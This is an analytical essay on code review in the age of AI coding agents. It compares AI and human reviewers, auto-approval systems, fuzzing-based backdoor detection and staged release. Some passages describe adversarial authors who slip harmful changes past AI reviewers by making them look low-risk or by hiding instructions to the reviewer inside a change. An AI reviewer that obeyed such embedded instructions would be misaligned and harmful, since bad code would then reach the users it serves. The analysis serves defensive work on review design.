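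The team does not yet have a "circuit breaker", a mechanism that would automatically tighten the approval rules if reverts or incidents increased. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval, as @IT reports.

Anthropic has been more cautious with the tools it sells. When it released its AI reviewer in March, it said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the tool would comment on pull requests but not approve them, which was "still a human call". In November it added an agent, Claude Approvals, that can approve changes a team's written policy allows, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). Anthropic advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode. It also warns that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service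 hands the reins to agents*. The policy is a file in the repository, so it needs a human owner, as the code-owners file does.

### How other companies divide the work

Vercel, a web hosting company, uses a classifier with only two labels. Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* explains that changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure always go to a person. Changes to styling, tests or documentation can merge without human review, as can refactoring and features that are switched off. At the photo-sharing service, Sam's billing change would go to a person, but a new colour for the upload button would not.

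Vercel's classifier must quote lines from the diff before it chooses a label, and it defaults to low risk if it finds no evidence of danger. That default works well for honest authors, since their harmless changes look safe. A malicious author will try to leave no visible evidence of danger, and can use the low-risk categories to help hide a harmful change. Part of the xz backdoor, for example, was hidden in files its author had added as test data.

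Meta approves some code changes automatically with a system called RADAR. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the system excludes open-source contributions, code covered by financial-reporting law, sensitive infrastructure and anything a reviewer has already rejected. Engineers reverted the changes RADAR approved a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was a fiftieth as high. Vaughan points out that RADAR approves only changes it has classified as low-risk, so they would probably have done better whoever reviewed them. Meta could measure the effect of human review by sending a random sample of the eligible changes to people and comparing the results.

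At Salesforce, a business software company, people still decide whether to approve changes. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that the volume of code rose by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Yet the time people spent reviewing the largest ones stopped growing or fell, a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with them. Salesforce responded with a tool that groups related edits, adds background from earlier work and points out risks before a person decides. *Scaling Code Reviews* describes early use as successful but does not report whether reviewers caught more faults.

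In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after several outages, Amazon would require a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon disputed the report's account of AI's role in the outages. Choosing changes by the author's rank gives inexperienced engineers a more knowledgeable reviewer, but the rule applies equally to a help page and a payment system. It also depends on authors disclosing that they used AI.

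### When a change is worth reading

All these companies are weighing the cost of a reviewer's time against the harm a review might prevent. Reading a change pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the probability that the change would do harm that the other checks have missed, *d* is the probability that the reviewer catches that harm, *L* is the loss if it gets through, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the remaining harm, the loss would be $200,000, and a review costs $50. If *p* is 0.001, the review prevents an expected loss of $100, so it is worthwhile. If *p* is 0.0001, it prevents an expected loss of only $10. The expected benefit equals the cost when *p* is 0.0005, or one change in 2,000.

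The value of *d* should be the rate at which reviewers catch the faults that reach them, not their general catch rate. If tests and AI reviewers have already removed the obvious faults, the rest are probably harder for people to see as well. With a catch rate of 0.2 instead of 0.5, reviewing the first change in the example is worth only $40 and no longer justifies the cost.

A *p* this small is also hard to measure. In August, Anthropic engineers made more than 3,000 changes in two weeks to speed up the company's website and desktop app, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). The team says none caused a customer-facing incident or rollback. If each change had a 0.0005 chance of causing an incident, there would still be about a 22% chance of making 3,000 changes without one. A company with the same record therefore couldn't tell whether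 it was above or below the break-even point in the example. Anthropic's record is even weaker evidence about unreviewed changes, because people approved all of these.

A team can sometimes reduce *L* more easily than it can estimate *p*. If only employees have a new feature and the team can switch it off in minutes, a fault might cost $2,000 instead of $200,000. Reading the change would then pay only if *p* were above 0.05. This limits the loss from a slow page or a broken button, but switching the feature off can't recover deleted photos or undo a password leak.

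The rule fails when an attacker can choose which category a change falls into, because it assigns a single *p* to each category. Suppose the photo service merges 10,000 low-risk changes a year without human review because accidents in this category are very rare. An insider who can make a harmful change look low-risk will use that category. Even if the other 9,999 changes are safe, *p* for the harmful one is the chance that the automated checks miss it, which could be close to 1.

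Adding reviewers to changes that people already read doesn't lower an attacker's chance of success if the attacker can choose a change that nobody reads and is more likely to succeed with it. If *s*₁ is the chance of success where a person reads the change and *s*₂ the chance where nobody does, an attacker free to choose succeeds with probability max(*s*₁, *s*₂). For example, if *s*₂ is 80% and a second reviewer for high-risk changes lowers *s*₁ from 50% to 25%, the attacker's chance is still 80%.

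One remedy is to design the system to limit the harm that unreviewed changes can do. If the company builds the help pages separately and gives them no access to accounts or pictures, a malicious edit there can do much less damage, whatever it looks like. Rules that require human review for certain file paths also help. They are cruder than a classifier, but an author can't avoid review under them by making a change sound harmless.

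The company can also have people review a random sample of the low-risk changes. With a 10% sample and a catch rate of 0.5, a single malicious change has a 5% chance of discovery, but someone who submitted 20 of them would have a 64% chance of being caught at least once. That might deter an employee who could lose their career, but it would do little to deter an outsider with a disposable account. The 1,000 reviews would cost $50,000 a year and prevent only about $10,000 of accidental harm, or $10 per review. The other $40,000 pays for deterrence and a better estimate of how safe low-risk changes are. The company has to draw the sample after the author has finished the change, and the author must not be able to influence the selection.

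### What the other checks catch

Automated tests take the fewest resources to run of any check and are the easiest to understand. They catch a fault that somebody anticipated every time it returns, but an author who has misunderstood the task will often write tests with the same misunderstanding. The tests' errors also aren't fully independent of the reviewer's, because a reviewer who sees that all the tests have passed may read less carefully.

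A formal proof covers far more cases, because it establishes that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification allows. A proof could show that the photo service never stores a file larger than 20 megabytes, including files no tester would have imagined. But the proof would still be valid if the program obeyed that limit and also sent every picture to a stranger. Somebody has to decide what the specification should include and may forget the same danger that a reviewer would overlook, but once the specification is right, a checked proof does not depend on anyone's attention.

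AI reviewers look for faults that nobody has specified. GitHub tested two models on ReviewBench, a benchmark built from 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, the two together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model arrangement caught 61.3%, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*. Two reviewers that each caught 61.3% would together catch 85% if the bugs they missed were unrelated. The real gain was much smaller, partly because the models shared the budget and probably also because they missed many of the same bugs.

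GitHub now offers three levels of AI review.

| Level | AI reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4, with a vote on findings | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3, plus one to check findings | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 minutes |
| Max | 8, plus one to check findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

GitHub tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews and the other two levels on 1.4 million pull requests, so the catch rates may not be strictly comparable. They also shouldn't be compared with human reviewers' 3% to 68% in the earlier experiments, because the flaws were different. Prices are easier to compare, and even the most expensive level costs less than a sixth of the $50 human review in the example, so it makes sense to run an AI review first and then ask what a person would add.

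A person and an AI reviewer seem to miss somewhat different things. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login system. Its AI reviewer flagged the problem, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone. The tool also flagged possible problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, where a human reader is most likely to tire. Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but more may have been wrong, since an engineer may ignore a doubtful finding without marking it. GitHub estimates that 75% of the comments from its Balanced level point to real issues.

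Human and AI reviewers probably overlap somewhat, because both read the same diff and the same description by the author, and people wrote much of the code that the models learned from. An AI reviewer may overlap even more with the agent that wrote the change, especially if both use the same model.

Repeated AI reviews can find faults that the first one missed. In one case at Anthropic, an AI reviewer and an agent went through more than 50 rounds of review and correction on a single pull request overnight. According to @IT, about 59% of the places the reviewer kept flagging were in code that had been there since the first round. The reviewer found a few more old bugs each time. The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews, and the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%. This saves time, but a higher pass rate doesn't show that the code contains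 fewer bugs.

Adversarial authors can get some flawed changes past AI reviewers, so a check that does not read the code is useful against deliberate harm.

Fuzzing is an automated check that runs a program on many automatically varied inputs and looks for problems, usually crashes. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) adapts it to look for backdoors with a tool called Lily. Lily records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm only if an input produces a combination of request types that is abnormal for the new version and that the old version does not produce from the same input.

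Attackers put a backdoor into the file-transfer program vsFTPd. The backdoor gave control of the server to anyone who logged in with a certain kind of username. The altered release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files. Lily narrowed these down to seven suspicious lines, which a person can read carefully in a few minutes.

The researchers tested Lily on 13 programs with real and artificial backdoors, in ten-minute runs. It detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on single commits and 83% of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless commits and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases, often because of very large merges. Because backdoors are extremely rare, most alarms would still be false. If one commit in 100,000 contained a backdoor, Lily would probably find it but would also raise about 200 false alarms. At $50 per review, investigating all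 the alarms would cost about $10,000, while reading every commit would cost $5 million.

Lily can only check code that the fuzzer runs. In 337 commits that changed code, fuzzing covered about 32% of the lines on average, mainly because the projects' fuzzing setups were incomplete. A backdoor that responds only to a secret key, like the one in xz, may also stay inactive during the test. Kokkonis and colleagues think Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, on vsFTPd, ProFTPD and PHP, but they do not include xz. The xz attackers also disabled automated fuzzing of the library, so the people who can change the code should not be able to turn off the check.

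Fuzzing fails in different ways from a human reviewer. A persuasive description, a senior author or a long queue has no effect on it. Some of its misses are random, so running it again helps. Lily found the backdoor in a sound library in 13 of 20 runs on the commit, and at that rate at least one of two runs would find it about 88% of the time. A second human reviewer often adds less than a second run does. More runs don't help if the fuzzer can't reach the code, but a person may notice a suspicious function that no test has ever run.

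Staged release is the last check. During the August project at Anthropic, engineers added nearly 200 temporary switches to control new code and released the riskiest changes to employees first. Real use can reveal faults that nobody predicted or tested for, and starting with a small group limits the damage. Freund found the xz backdoor at a similar stage. But staged release works only when the harm is visible. A feature that secretly copies passwords may seem to work normally while it reaches every user. Someone reading the code could spot the copying, so code review and staged release complement each other, but a well-hidden backdoor can get past both.

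### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that people should stop reviewing most changes. He is a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and his argument has three parts:

- Agents can now serve every purpose of review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge of the code, faster and at lower cost than people can.
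- Having agents write code while people must review it is a dead end. Agents produce plausible code with subtle errors, so reviewers approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, while the queue keeps growing.
- As agents catch more defects, fewer remain that only a person would find, but a person's time costs as much as before.

He would have independent agents review code written by other agents. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

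The evidence on routine approvals and growing workloads gives the second part a good deal of support. But showing that people are poor at checking agents' code doesn't show that agents are good at it. Monperrus presents no new experiment on this. His main evidence is a benchmark in which agents repair problems that someone has already described, while a reviewer has to find the problems first. ReviewBench is a closer test, and it supports him only in part. AI reviewers catch most critical bugs for a few dollars but miss about a third.

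The third part states the expected-loss rule in words. It is correct if *d* falls as agents catch the easier faults, but it applies to only one change at a time. If a company merges ten times as many changes and its agents halve the harm from each, the total harm is still five times as great. That may justify more human attention overall, concentrated on fewer changes.

Monperrus considers several objections himself. An AI reviewer may approve a change without revealing any doubt, so he proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. Agents that write and review code may share blind spots, so he would have specialised security models approve sensitive code. He also acknowledges that malicious authors can hide instructions to the reviewer inside a change, and that no complete defence exists. He describes this as a weakness human reviewers do not have. However, authors can persuade,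 hurry or exhaust human reviewers.

People and AI systems have different weaknesses, which is probably the best reason to have a person review changes that an attacker would want to make. The attacker then has to deceive both, and what works on one may fail on the other. A second AI reviewer adds less protection, particularly if it uses a similar model. The person adds this protection only if they read the change, and Monperrus rightly doubts that they will when they have hundreds to approve.

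People also learn the code by reviewing it. Nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of the program, and the team believes nobody needs one (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). When engineers want to understand part of it, they ask Claude to explain it, which takes a few minutes. This is reasonable for most questions, but less satisfactory for checking whether an agent has done something wrong, because somebody then has to judge the code without relying on the agent's explanation.

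Monperrus and the Claude Code team disagree less than his title suggests. He keeps human review for high-risk changes, and the team lets low-risk changes merge without it. They differ on the changes in between. Monperrus considers agents' approval sufficient for bug fixes and small new features, whereas the team still requires human review for ordinary product changes. The team's caution carries some weight because it has a strong commercial incentive to trust its own AI reviewer and more data on it than any outsider, although it intends to reduce human review further.

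### Approval by outside boards

People who want fewer approvals often cite DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now part of Google. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim analysed four years of surveys with more than 23,000 responses. One topic was how teams approved changes before deploying them. Some teams needed approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, for every change. Others needed it only for high-risk changes, relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process.

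Teams that needed outside approval for every change released software more slowly and less often, and took longer to restore service after a failure. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams that relied on peer review or had no approval process performed better overall. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not clearly related to performance.

The surveys show an association but don't establish its cause. A company with fragile software may set up a board because its releases keep failing, so the board could be preventing failures and still appear useless. Respondents also reported their own teams' performance and could count only the failures they knew about. The research did not measure how many malicious changes anyone caught, and it predates coding agents.

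Teams that relied on review by colleagues were among the better performers, but teams with no approval process also did well, so this finding neither counts against such review nor shows that it prevents failures. A board typically meets days after the work is finished and judges a summary of the change, whereas a colleague can read the diff and run the code. A company that sends its riskiest changes to a senior manager who does neither has in effect set up a board, even if the approval appears on GitHub as a code review.
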